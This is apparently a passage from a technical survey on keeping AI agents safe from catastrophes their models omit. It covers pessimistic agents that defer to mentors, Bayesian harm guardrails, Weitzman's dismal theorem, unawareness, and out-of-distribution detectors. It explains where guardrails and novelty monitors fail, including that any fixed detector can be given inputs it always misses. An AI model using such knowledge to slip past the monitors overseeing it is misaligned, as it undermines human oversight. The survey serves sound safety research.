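The denominator is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. If that weight is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-8}$. This allows the weight to fall a hundredfold through bad luck, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$. The agent must then plan for every model except the least likely ones, which together hold at most a hundred-millionth of its belief. With $\beta=0.99$, the formula gives −9,999, so there is no guarantee.

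Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first actions, so that evidence raises the weight of the true world before the agent takes control. But this evidence leaves $c_E$ unchanged. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, an event that takes 20 extra bits to describe has a $c_E$ of about one in a million. The agent would then need $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-8}$ even if it were practically certain about everything else.

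### What the guarantee costs

The theorem assumes that the agent's set of models contains both the true world and $\mu_E$. If a designer supplies 50 simulators, including a perfect copy of the real world, the theorem still doesn't apply unless another simulator matches that copy but stops giving rewards after $E$. Cohen and Hutter meet the condition by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory. No computer could update beliefs over so many models, and Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is tractable only with very simple sets. The guarantee also doesn't cover events that none of the models can express.

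The proof also does not depend on $E$ being bad. There is a model in which the first trip along a new bypass ends all reward, and safe trips on other roads are no evidence against that model. The agent therefore avoids the bypass if it can. Some first occurrences are unavoidable, such as the first trip in a new calendar year. Every plan then has a worst-case value of zero, so the mentor has to take over. A positive reward afterwards disproves that particular model, since it predicted zero reward for ever.

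A set that includes every model with a weight above $10^{-8}$ could keep a mentor very busy, because it could contain nearly 100 million models, and many might concern different harmless novelties. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism need not be crippling. They say people "very often" miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, and an agent with $\beta=0.99$ could exploit these patterns. But the guarantee above requires $\beta=0.99999999$, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

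The theorem also does not rule out the mentor causing $E$. If a careless mentor drives onto the cracked bridge once and gets across, this disproves $\mu_E$, and the agent may then drive onto the bridge too.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a framework in which a single hypothesis can be a set of possible worlds, such as every world in which the bridge survives at least 99% of crossings. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed value across the set instead of averaging over its members. Designers can therefore leave open details that a normal prior would force them to specify, but they must still make the set wide enough to include the danger.

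### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result with an agent that averages over its models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, which it never receives. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new.

Suppose $L=1{,}000$ and a familiar plan earns 1 point per step. Models with a combined weight of 99% predict that a new plan would also earn 1 point per step, and the rest predict a permanent reward of −1,000. The new plan's weighted average is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the agent stays with the familiar plan. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has a value of −1 or less. The mentor needs to know one safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

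Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent never brings about a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so. Their safety bound is tighter than Cohen and Hutter's because it doesn't depend on the environment's complexity. They also prove sublinear regret compared with the best mentor, whereas Cohen and Hutter gave no rate of learning.

However, the rate can be extremely slow. At step $t$ the agent starts a period of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and each period lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the probability after a million steps is 1% and each period lasts about 230 steps, so mentors control the agent roughly 70% of the time. After a trillion steps they control it about 4% of the time.

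A large $L$ makes the performance guarantee much weaker. $L$ has to be about two million before a catastrophe model with a weight of one in a million can trigger the mentor. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall contains the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. With $L$ this large, that term exceeds the largest possible total until $T$ is more than $10^{40}$ steps. The agent may learn much sooner than this worst-case bound implies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

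*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to imitation and summarises the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". A common safeguard uses the KL divergence to penalise an agent for departing from a model of trusted human behaviour. Suppose the humans would never take a certain action, but a Bayesian model of them gives it a probability of 1% to reflect uncertainty. An agent that takes the action every time incurs a penalty of only $\ln 100\approx4.6$ per decision, which a large reward could outweigh. A pessimistic model uses the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the humans assigns to the action. If that probability is zero, the penalty for taking the action is infinite. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1 across all actions, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

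Real systems would have to approximate these ideal agents. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out how accurate a learned predictor must be for an agent using it to defer to a mentor at the same times as the ideal agent. But it also constructs a counterexample in which matching these decisions does not ensure that the agent avoids the event. Safety proofs for an ideal agent therefore don't automatically apply to an approximation, even one that defers at the same times.

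### Bounds on the probability of harm

Researchers can also use plausible worlds to check the actions of a separate agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the possible theories about the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If only that member predicts harm, the others would outvote them. It is safer to judge the agent's action by the plausible theory that predicts the most harm.

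The simpler bound applies when observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. For a proposed action, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the probability of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true probability, but the proof doesn't specify how much data is needed.

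A second bound covers data that depend on earlier actions, as an agent's data usually do. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to CVaR.) If the true theory has prior weight $w^*$ and $\alpha<\delta w^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is never below the true probability of harm. With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta=5\%$, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005. If $w^*$ is zero, no value of $\alpha$ is small enough.

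Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a game with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn points. The game "explodes" if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable options are also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. Each game lasts up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

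The guardrail rarely blocked anything when $\alpha$ was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per step, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

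The agent in this game knows in advance that high rewards cause explosions, and it knows the threshold. It is uncertain only about which options give high rewards, and its prior includes the right answer. The experiment therefore tests caution about a known type of harm. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the weights and of finding an alarming but plausible theory quickly enough.

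In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the predictive system proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They want to train a network to approximate Bayesian beliefs without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. Under assumptions about training, they prove an upper bound on the probability that the resulting network understates harm in a coordinated way. The theorem compares the network with ideal Bayesian beliefs, which may themselves be wrong. For example, if the prior assigns no probability to a bridge being cracked, even a perfectly honest predictor will approve crossing it. They write that whether the ideal beliefs account for the relevant hazards is a "separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

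### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A prior that does give weight to unseen disasters can determine the whole decision. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed this for climate policy with what Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

Let $y$ be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and let $e^{-\eta y}$ be the value of one extra unit of consumption in that future. With $\eta=2$, a unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption. If $y$ follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and a known spread $s$, the average value is

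$$\mathbb E[e^{-\eta y}]=e^{-\eta m+\eta^2s^2/2},$$

which is finite. But an analyst has to estimate the spread from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that remain plausible gives Student's *t*-distribution, whose tail falls off only as a power of $y$. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially as $y$ falls, and an exponential outgrows any power, so the average is infinite. Weitzman emphasises that this fattening of the tail survives Bayesian learning. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law after any finite number of them.

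Taken literally, the result would justify giving up almost everything today for a little protection in the worst futures. Critics reply that it requires both a fat tail and a value of extra consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Setting a lowest possible level of consumption makes the calculation finite. The result also can't guide a decision if the expected loss is infinite under every policy.

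However, setting a minimum shifts the problem to choosing it. The table uses $\eta=2$, a centre of $y=0$, a fitted scale of 0.2 and four observations, which give a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Every outcome below the minimum counts as the minimum. For comparison, unchanged consumption has a value of 1.

| Lowest possible consumption | Probability of reaching it | Value of an extra unit there | Contribution to the average |
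|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's | 0.07% | 100 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.009% | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 1 million | 27 |
| One millionth | 0.0003% | 1 trillion | 3.3 million |

The four observations give no basis for choosing between the rows. If the minimum is fixed, more data would help a lot. With 31 observations and the same scale, even the last row would contribute practically nothing. The critics are therefore right that the infinity comes from futures with almost no consumption. But when data are scarce, two minimums that both seem defensible can give answers that differ thirtyfold.

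Pessimistic agents need such a minimum too. Cohen and Hutter set it at a reward of zero, and Ebtekar and Cohen at $-L$. Suppose an agent otherwise expects 1 point per step. If $L$ is 1,000, a catastrophe model can trigger the mentor only if its weight is above about one in 500. If $L$ is two million, this threshold falls to one in a million. The designer has to choose $L$ without evidence from the agent's record, because the agent has never received a reward of $-L$.

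## Catastrophes the agent has no way to describe

A prior can give weight only to worlds that the agent can describe. Designers largely determine which worlds those are when they choose the agent's sensors and list its states, often long before anyone thinks about priors.

### A robot without a gas sensor

Suppose a robot cleans flats. In every room it records the floor plan, the dirt on the floor and its battery level, but it has no gas sensor. One room in 10,000 has a gas leak, and if the robot cleans that room, a spark from its motor causes an explosion. The loss is 1 for cleaning a safe room, 100,000 for an explosion and 20 for skipping a room, because someone else then has to clean it.

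A leaking room and a safe room with the same plan and dirt are one state to the robot. It therefore averages their losses, and its estimate for cleaning is

$$0.9999\times 1+0.0001\times 100{,}000\approx 11.$$

This is the correct average over all rooms but doesn't match any individual room. A robot that minimizes the average penalty cleans them all, since 11 is less than 20. With a gas sensor, it could clean the safe rooms and skip the leaking ones, for an average penalty of about 1.

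Risk aversion changes the robot's choice but doesn't help it tell dangerous rooms from safe ones. The CVaR for the worst 1% of rooms is about 1,001 for cleaning and 20 for skipping, so a robot that minimises CVaR prevents explosions only by skipping every room, including the safe ones. More data doesn't help, because further visits only make the estimate of 11 more precise.

This robot registers an explosion as a loss, but if the gas instead poisons the tenants after the robot has left, the log shows a clean floor and a cost of 1, much like the log of the leaking tanker lorry.

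*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that trains in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road it fails to pull over for an ambulance, because a road with an ambulance looks the same to it as a road without one. More training in that simulator cannot correct this. An agent with a missing feature may also act as if the feature had a fixed value, as the cleaning robot does when it treats the air in every room as safe. In an example from *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), an actor that cannot see colour probably assumes that the colour is green.

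Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a state a *blind spot* if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state. A single report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but the state could still be one after any number of approvals. For example, an inspector who checks the robot's work in 1,000 random rooms has a 90% chance of finding no leak.

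Their remedy uses an observer with better information, such as a human, who corrects the agent or demonstrates the task. The agent learns from this feedback to predict its blind spots, so it can ask for help there. In two simple games, this method predicted blind spots better than simpler methods did. However, it assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as the size or colour of emergency vehicles. The robot can learn to ask for help in rooms with a particular floor plan if most leaks occur there, but it has to ask everywhere or nowhere if leaks are unrelated to anything it records.

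### Low probability, zero probability and no entry

Decision theorists call this condition *unawareness*. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, prefer the term "limited awareness". They define a person as aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without first gathering evidence or thinking further. Early industrialists were unaware that their factories could warm the planet. Someone who forgets to consider their health when comparing two jobs is unaware in the same sense, even though they know that jobs can damage health.

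Suppose three agents are offered a bet that pays $1 million if the next room contains gas. The first gives gas a probability of one in a million and would pay up to $1. The second gives it a probability of zero and would pay nothing. The third is unaware of gas, so it cannot name a price for the bet, but it cleans rooms exactly as the second agent does.

Steele and Stefánsson simplify a decision Australia faced in the 1920s about whether to release a moth that might eat an invasive cactus. Their decision-maker lists two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it doesn't, and never considers that the moth might eat native plants instead. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but other imported pest controls in Australia turned out badly.

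Awareness can grow in two ways. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a tenant assumes that their flat will stay available, whether or not the rent rises. Adding "the landlord sells the flat" is an *expansion*, because it is incompatible with both old possibilities. Adding gas to the robot's states is a *refinement*, because it splits "dirty kitchen" into a dirty kitchen with gas and one without.

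*MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) adapts the standard model of reinforcement learning to an agent that initially knows only some of the states and actions. The agent can search for new actions with a special *explore* action. It can also discover new states by trying actions it already knows, so it may discover the state "building destroyed" by destroying a building.

### Reverse Bayesianism

In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the remaining ones share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes the reverse process, in which someone discovers a new possibility and each old one loses the same proportion of its probability to it.

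In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies the outcome of every available action. Two actions with two possible outcomes make $2^2=4$ states, and the discovery of a third outcome raises the number to $3^2=9$. From assumptions about consistent preferences before and after the discovery, they prove that

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(s')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s')}$$

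for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that the person considered possible.

Suppose the robot's designers have listed three outcomes of cleaning a room and then learn that an explosion is a fourth, with a loss of 100,000. If they assign it probability $q$, reverse Bayesianism requires them to multiply each old probability by $1-q$.

| Probability of an explosion | Floor cleaned (cost 1) | Robot stuck (cost 20) | Vase broken (cost 50) | CVaR, worst 1% |
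|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 90% | 8% | 2% | 50 |
| One in a million | 90.000% | 8.000% | 2.000% | 60 |
| One in 10,000 | 89.991% | 7.999% | 2.000% | 1,050 |
| One in 100 | 89.1% | 7.92% | 1.98% | 100,000 |

A stuck robot is four times as likely as a broken vase in every row, so every row satisfies the rule. But CVaR ranges from 60 to 100,000 across the rows, and the rule gives no reason to prefer any of these values.

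Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of the new event. They reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply a prior either, and that in both cases the probability can be inferred from a person's choices between bets. This is a fair defence of a theory about rational people, but it doesn't help the robot's designers. They can't infer $q$ from the robot's choices, because those choices depend on the $q$ they enter.

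The same rule covers an excluded catastrophe, which the agent could describe but considered impossible. Karni and Vierø's example comes from French hospitals in Panama, where doctors stood the bed legs in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but not the link between them.

Reverse Bayesianism can fail even for the old possibilities. In a counterexample from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although the rule requires the ratio of their probabilities to stay the same. Steele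 and Stefánsson keep the rule only when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing the old ones.

Economists have also loosened the rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends it to discoveries that carry information about the old possibilities, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of those possibilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the original rule to someone who draws objects one by one and finds a new kind.

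### "Something not on my list"

A decision-maker can also prepare before the discovery by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something I haven't thought of", to the list. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two versions. The objective catch-all covers every possibility the agent has left out. They doubt that anyone can reason with it, since the agent would have to grasp all possibilities, including those it cannot express. The subjective catch-all covers only possibilities that the agent suspects it has missed and might identify later. They accept this version, but only for agents that realise their list may be incomplete.

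Their main example is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose a policy-maker expects the plan to yield a benefit of 10 under every outcome on the list, and doing nothing to yield 0. If the policy-maker also gives the catch-all a probability of 5% and a loss of 300, the plan's expected value is $0.95\times10-0.05\times300=-5.5$. Rejecting the plan is then rational, even though it looks good in every scenario anyone has described.

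The 5% might come from how often past surprises occurred. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin that sets the probability this way. If a company has launched 40 robots, and three of them caused a kind of harm missing from the safety analysis, it could start with 3/40, or 7.5%. That estimate depends on which earlier launches the company counts as similar.

Steele and Stefánsson also propose a consistency condition. Suppose you think that once you learn what the catch-all contains, you are equally likely to give it a probability of 10% or 50%. You should then give it 30% now, unless you expect the discovery to distort your judgement. The condition rules out some combinations of beliefs, but it doesn't tell you whether 10% and 50% were sensible forecasts.

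The loss is harder to choose. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, assign a value even to consequences that nobody can imagine and that may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson interpret this value as how much the person likes surprises in general, and argue that it should also depend on experience. For example, a policy-maker might expect a loss because earlier technologies did damage that nobody foresaw. But a company that averages its own past surprises has survived all of them, so the average omits any that would have destroyed it.

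### What a catch-all does to CVaR

Steele and Stefánsson leave special attitudes to risk aside, but a catch-all fits easily into CVaR. Let $c$ be its probability and $\ell$ its loss, which is larger than any loss on the list. If $c$ is smaller than $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{c}{\alpha}\,\ell+\left(1-\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)T,$$

where $T$ is the average of the listed losses that fill the rest of the tail. For the cleaning robot with its three original outcomes, $T$ is 50 at the 1% level. With $c=0.1\%$, CVaR is 145 if the designers choose a loss of 1,000 and 100,045 if they choose a million. Risk aversion now has something to work on, but it multiplies a guess.

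If $c$ is at least as large as $\alpha$, the catch-all fills the whole tail and CVaR equals $\ell$. Suppose one cleaning method breaks a vase in 2% of rooms and another in 20%, and both have a catch-all probability of 1%. At the 1% level they have the same CVaR, so the robot has no reason to choose the method that breaks fewer vases. Giving every action the same large allowance for the unknown can therefore make a risk-averse agent indifferent to dangers it knows about.

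A catch-all is more useful if its probability differs between actions. Suppose a familiar cleaning fluid has $c=0.01\%$, a new one has $c=0.1\%$, and they are otherwise alike. The robot then prefers the familiar fluid for any $\ell$ above 50, so the designers don't need an exact figure for the loss unless they have to decide how much extra dirt to tolerate to avoid the new fluid.

They also need to know which actions are more likely to have surprising results. Steele and Stefánsson suggest treating novelty and complexity as signs of this. The next section covers methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

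Experience can also mislead an agent about its catch-all. Suppose the robot starts with a catch-all probability of one in 1,000 and lowers it to $1/(1{,}000+n)$ after $n$ uneventful rooms. After 99,000 such rooms, the probability is one in 100,000. If the gas poisons tenants without leaving a trace in the log, the robot counts those rooms as uneventful too and lowers the probability further.

### Hypotheses that nobody wrote

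An agent could try replacing the catch-all with a much longer list of world-models, such as Cohen and Hutter's set of every world-model that a program can run within certain limits. Their theorem then covers events nobody thought of beforehand, as long as a simple enough program can recognise them from the agent's history.

Some of these programs contain hidden features. Suppose rooms explode more often in some buildings than in others. A program that gives each building a hidden feature, which an engineer would recognise as bad pipes, predicts the robot's losses better than a program without one. So the robot could learn to avoid leaking buildings even though it has no gas sensor and no concept of gas.

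This supports critics who think that a sufficiently rich hypothesis space removes the problem. They argue that an agent that gives some weight to every computable world is never unaware of anything computable, so every discovery is ordinary Bayesian learning and reverse Bayesianism is unnecessary. The philosophers Maher and Henderson tried something similar, using abstract placeholders for theories not yet formulated. Steele and Stefánsson object that such models allow only the kinds of discovery that the placeholders can represent, but a list of all programs is much less restrictive.

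Even that list leaves out any harm that does not affect the agent's observations. If the agent's history is the same whether or not the tenants are poisoned, every program that reads it gives the same answer in both cases. Critics can reply that this calls for better sensors, not a different theory of belief. They would be right about the cleaning robot, though someone would still have to know that gas is worth measuring.

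The more serious reply is that a real agent has to limit the length of the programs it considers, so it cannot describe any event that takes a longer program to recognise. There are about $2.5\times10^{30}$ binary programs of up to 100 bits, about the length of twelve characters of text. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 80,000 years to try them all. People can easily say "There is a child in this image", but a program that recognises children from pixels may be millions of bits long.

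Even below the limit, a practical agent cannot run every model, so it has to search for good ones. The search usually favours short models that fit the record. A model in which some new event ends in disaster fits an uneventful record just as well as the same model without the disaster, but it is longer. The search therefore tends to discard it, and the disaster gets no weight. A search aimed at models that predict disasters would do better if it could find them quickly enough.

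## Recognising unfamiliar states and treating them as dangerous

A neural network assigns a value to every state, including states the agent has never visited, so most modern agents do give unseen hazards some weight. The network might value an unvisited cliff edge at −5,000 points or at 5, but either number is a side effect of fitting the states the agent did visit, and no data correct it. One remedy is to recognise that a state is unfamiliar and deliberately give it a low value, which the agent can do without knowing what the danger is.

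### Why learning from a fixed record favours overestimates

Suppose a delivery company trains an agent on old driving records. On one mountain bend, vans that drove at 30, 40 and 50 km/h earned 3, 4 and 5 points, because faster deliveries score higher. A network that continues this pattern predicts 9 points for 90 km/h. A van would leave the road at that speed, but nobody tried it, so nothing in the records contradicts the prediction.

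Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. Many algorithms make it worse because they learn from the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated return from taking action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. The maximum tends to select an action that the network overestimates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. With 100 actions it averages 2.5. The target then carries the error back to the state before the bend, and from there to earlier states.

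An agent that can act will eventually try the overrated action and correct its estimate, losing a van in the process. An offline agent can't collect new data, so its error remains.

The problem also occurs without neural networks. *Q-learning* is the standard algorithm that uses the target above. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when it stores its values in a table and learns from a fixed record, it treats every untried action as leading to a final state worth the table's initial value for that action. If the van loses a point per minute, its recorded routes are worth −30 and −40, and the table starts at zero, the algorithm rates every untried turning above both recorded routes.

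Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents to control a simulated one-legged robot, using the same algorithm and the same million steps, but only one agent had chosen the actions. The other, an offline agent that learned only from the record of those steps, did much worse in every trial. When the record came from an expert, the offline agent soon preferred actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew out of control. Their remedy restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the record.

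Risk aversion does not solve this problem. A distributional algorithm extrapolates a whole distribution of returns to 90 km/h, and the data support its estimate of the worst returns no better than its estimate of the average.

### Four ways to measure novelty

An input is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the data the agent trained on. A detector gives every input a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives formulas for several common scores.

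*Ensemble disagreement* uses several models that have trained on different random samples of the same record. For a state and an action, each of $M$ models predicts the next state, and the score is the spread of the predictions around their average:

$$z=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\big\|^2.$$

If five models predict that a braking van will slide 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 metres, the score, which is the variance of their predictions, is 0.4, but it rises to about 69 if they predict 2, 8, 10, 13 and 27 metres on ice. The method fails when the models make the same mistake. For example, five networks that all continue the straight line through the van's speeds will agree on 9 points for 90 km/h.

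A *density* estimate measures how crowded the record is around an input. A common version places a small bump on each recorded point and adds up the bumps at the input. The score is minus the logarithm of the total. This method needs no model of what happens next, but it works poorly when each input contains many measurements. Eight measurements, each divided into ten ranges, give 100 million combinations, and a record of a million steps leaves at least 99% of them empty. The estimate then depends heavily on how wide the designer makes the bumps.

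*Feature distance* first passes the input through a trained network and takes the network's internal summary of it, called its features. If $x$ is this summary, $\mu$ the average over the training data and $\Sigma$ a matrix describing their spread, the Mahalanobis distance gives the score

$$z=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

If a single feature averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, an input at 65 is three standard deviations away and scores 3² = 9. This score can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network learns only features that help with its own task. A network trained to tell cats from trucks, for example, may summarise a dog in the same way as a cat.

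The last signal is *prediction error on a random target*. The designer creates a network $f$ with random weights and never trains it. The designer then trains a second network $\hat f$ to copy the outputs of $f$ on the recorded states, and the score is $\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2$. The target is meaningless, so a large error shows only that $\hat f$ has had little training near $x$. Designers often use this score to reward exploration, but a cautious agent can use it as a penalty. However, $\hat f$ may also copy $f$ accurately on states outside its training data, and those states then get a low score even though they are new.

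### What a score of 0.98 means

Löhr and colleagues, whose credal agent avoided the dangerous shortcut, also tested their method as a novelty detector for images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each new image, the method counts the training images with similar features, giving closer ones more weight. This weighted count replaces the visit count from the driving task, so an image with few close neighbours gets a large credal set. The novelty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in that set, where entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the ten kinds.

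The method scored 0.931 on CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of object, and 0.980 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The best of six rival methods scored 0.918 and 0.972. These figures are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

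A detector on the road classifies one scene at a time, and nearly all scenes are familiar. Suppose 100 scenes in a million are unfamiliar. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how many false alarms the detector raises at each detection rate.

| AUROC | Unfamiliar scenes detected, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.980 | 95 | 104,000 |
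| 0.980 | 21 | 100 |
| 0.931 | 95 | 325,000 |
| 0.931 | 5 | 100 |

In the first row, only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine, and a van that stopped at every alarm would stop in a tenth of all scenes. Raising the threshold until there are only 100 false alarms means missing 79 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes.

A novelty score can still be useful without a yes-or-no alarm. Löhr and colleagues blurred and distorted images of blood cells by increasing amounts. The credal sets from their method grew as the network's accuracy fell, while those from the other methods barely changed. An agent could become gradually more careful as the set grows.

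### Detectors that answer a different question

Löhr and colleagues qualify their own results with an argument from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Most out-of-distribution detectors for images reuse a network trained to classify familiar images, and measure whether its features are unusual or its classification is uncertain. Neither measurement directly tests whether an image comes from a different source.

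In one demonstration, the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Feature distance identified dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. A better distance formula cannot separate images that have the same features. Larger networks learn more features, but only slowly. Li and colleagues estimate that, on one difficult collection of new images, no detector using the features of even the largest network they tested could reach an AUROC of 0.95.

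A network's uncertainty about an image's class is also a poor guide to whether the image is unfamiliar. A photograph of a desk with several objects on it could belong to several classes, so the network's confidence is low, although such photographs are common in its training data. The common confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images also often pass as familiar. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

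Ensembles are supposed to help by measuring epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. In a small experiment, more training data made a Bayesian classifier worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The objection is strongest for models with so few parameters that the data can determine them completely. A model flexible enough to fit the familiar data in several ways may still be uncertain far from those data, however many there are. But designers have to build in that flexibility, because fitting the familiar data doesn't require it.

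Researchers have found that some density models assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. These models seem more direct, since they estimate how likely an input is under the training distribution, but density can mislead in many dimensions. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The point where all the measurements are zero has the highest density, about $e^{500}$ times that of a typical input. But real inputs practically never fall near that point, because 1,000 small deviations add up to a distance of about 32. A detector that uses density would therefore treat an all-zero input as more normal than any real one.

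A more accurate density model may not be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues made one model fit its training images less well, it became steadily better at detecting images from other sources. Ideally, a detector would compare how likely an input is under the new source with how likely it is under the old one, but a model of the old source provides only the second of these likelihoods.

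Any usable detector has to accept most familiar inputs, so it also accepts new inputs that it can't distinguish from them. For any fixed detector, we can construct a new kind of input that it always misses. Detection can be learned only under some assumption about the new inputs, such as that they always lie at least a certain distance from the recorded ones in features the detector measures.

Designers sometimes use examples to teach a detector what counts as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans in this extra class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. A detector trained with fog and snow as its examples of unfamiliar conditions may likewise flag sleet but not a missing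 bridge.

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, which only need to learn what distinguishes one class from another, such as cats from trucks. A robot's model of its own movements must learn more than that, because it has to predict what happens next. But training still doesn't reward learning anything that leaves those predictions unchanged, such as the smell of gas in a kitchen.

### Tests on a simulated moon lander

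Mittag and colleagues tested novelty detectors on a reinforcement learning agent that lands a simulated spacecraft using eight measurements, such as height, speed and tilt. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs per fault. Each fault began 166 steps into a run of up to 500 steps. The table shows the detector with the best AUROC for each of seven faults. False alarms are the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured at the detector's own threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means it never raised an alarm.

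| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Recent patterns | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| All readings shift suddenly | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement is 2.2 times too large | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements gradually become too large | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
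| Readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements too large only with the main engine | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The "recent patterns" detector tracks statistics such as averages and trends over the last few steps. The prediction-error detector uses an ensemble to predict the next state and measures how far the closest prediction is from what happened. It had the best average AUROC, 0.874, compared with 0.730 for density, 0.720 for ensemble disagreement and 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance.

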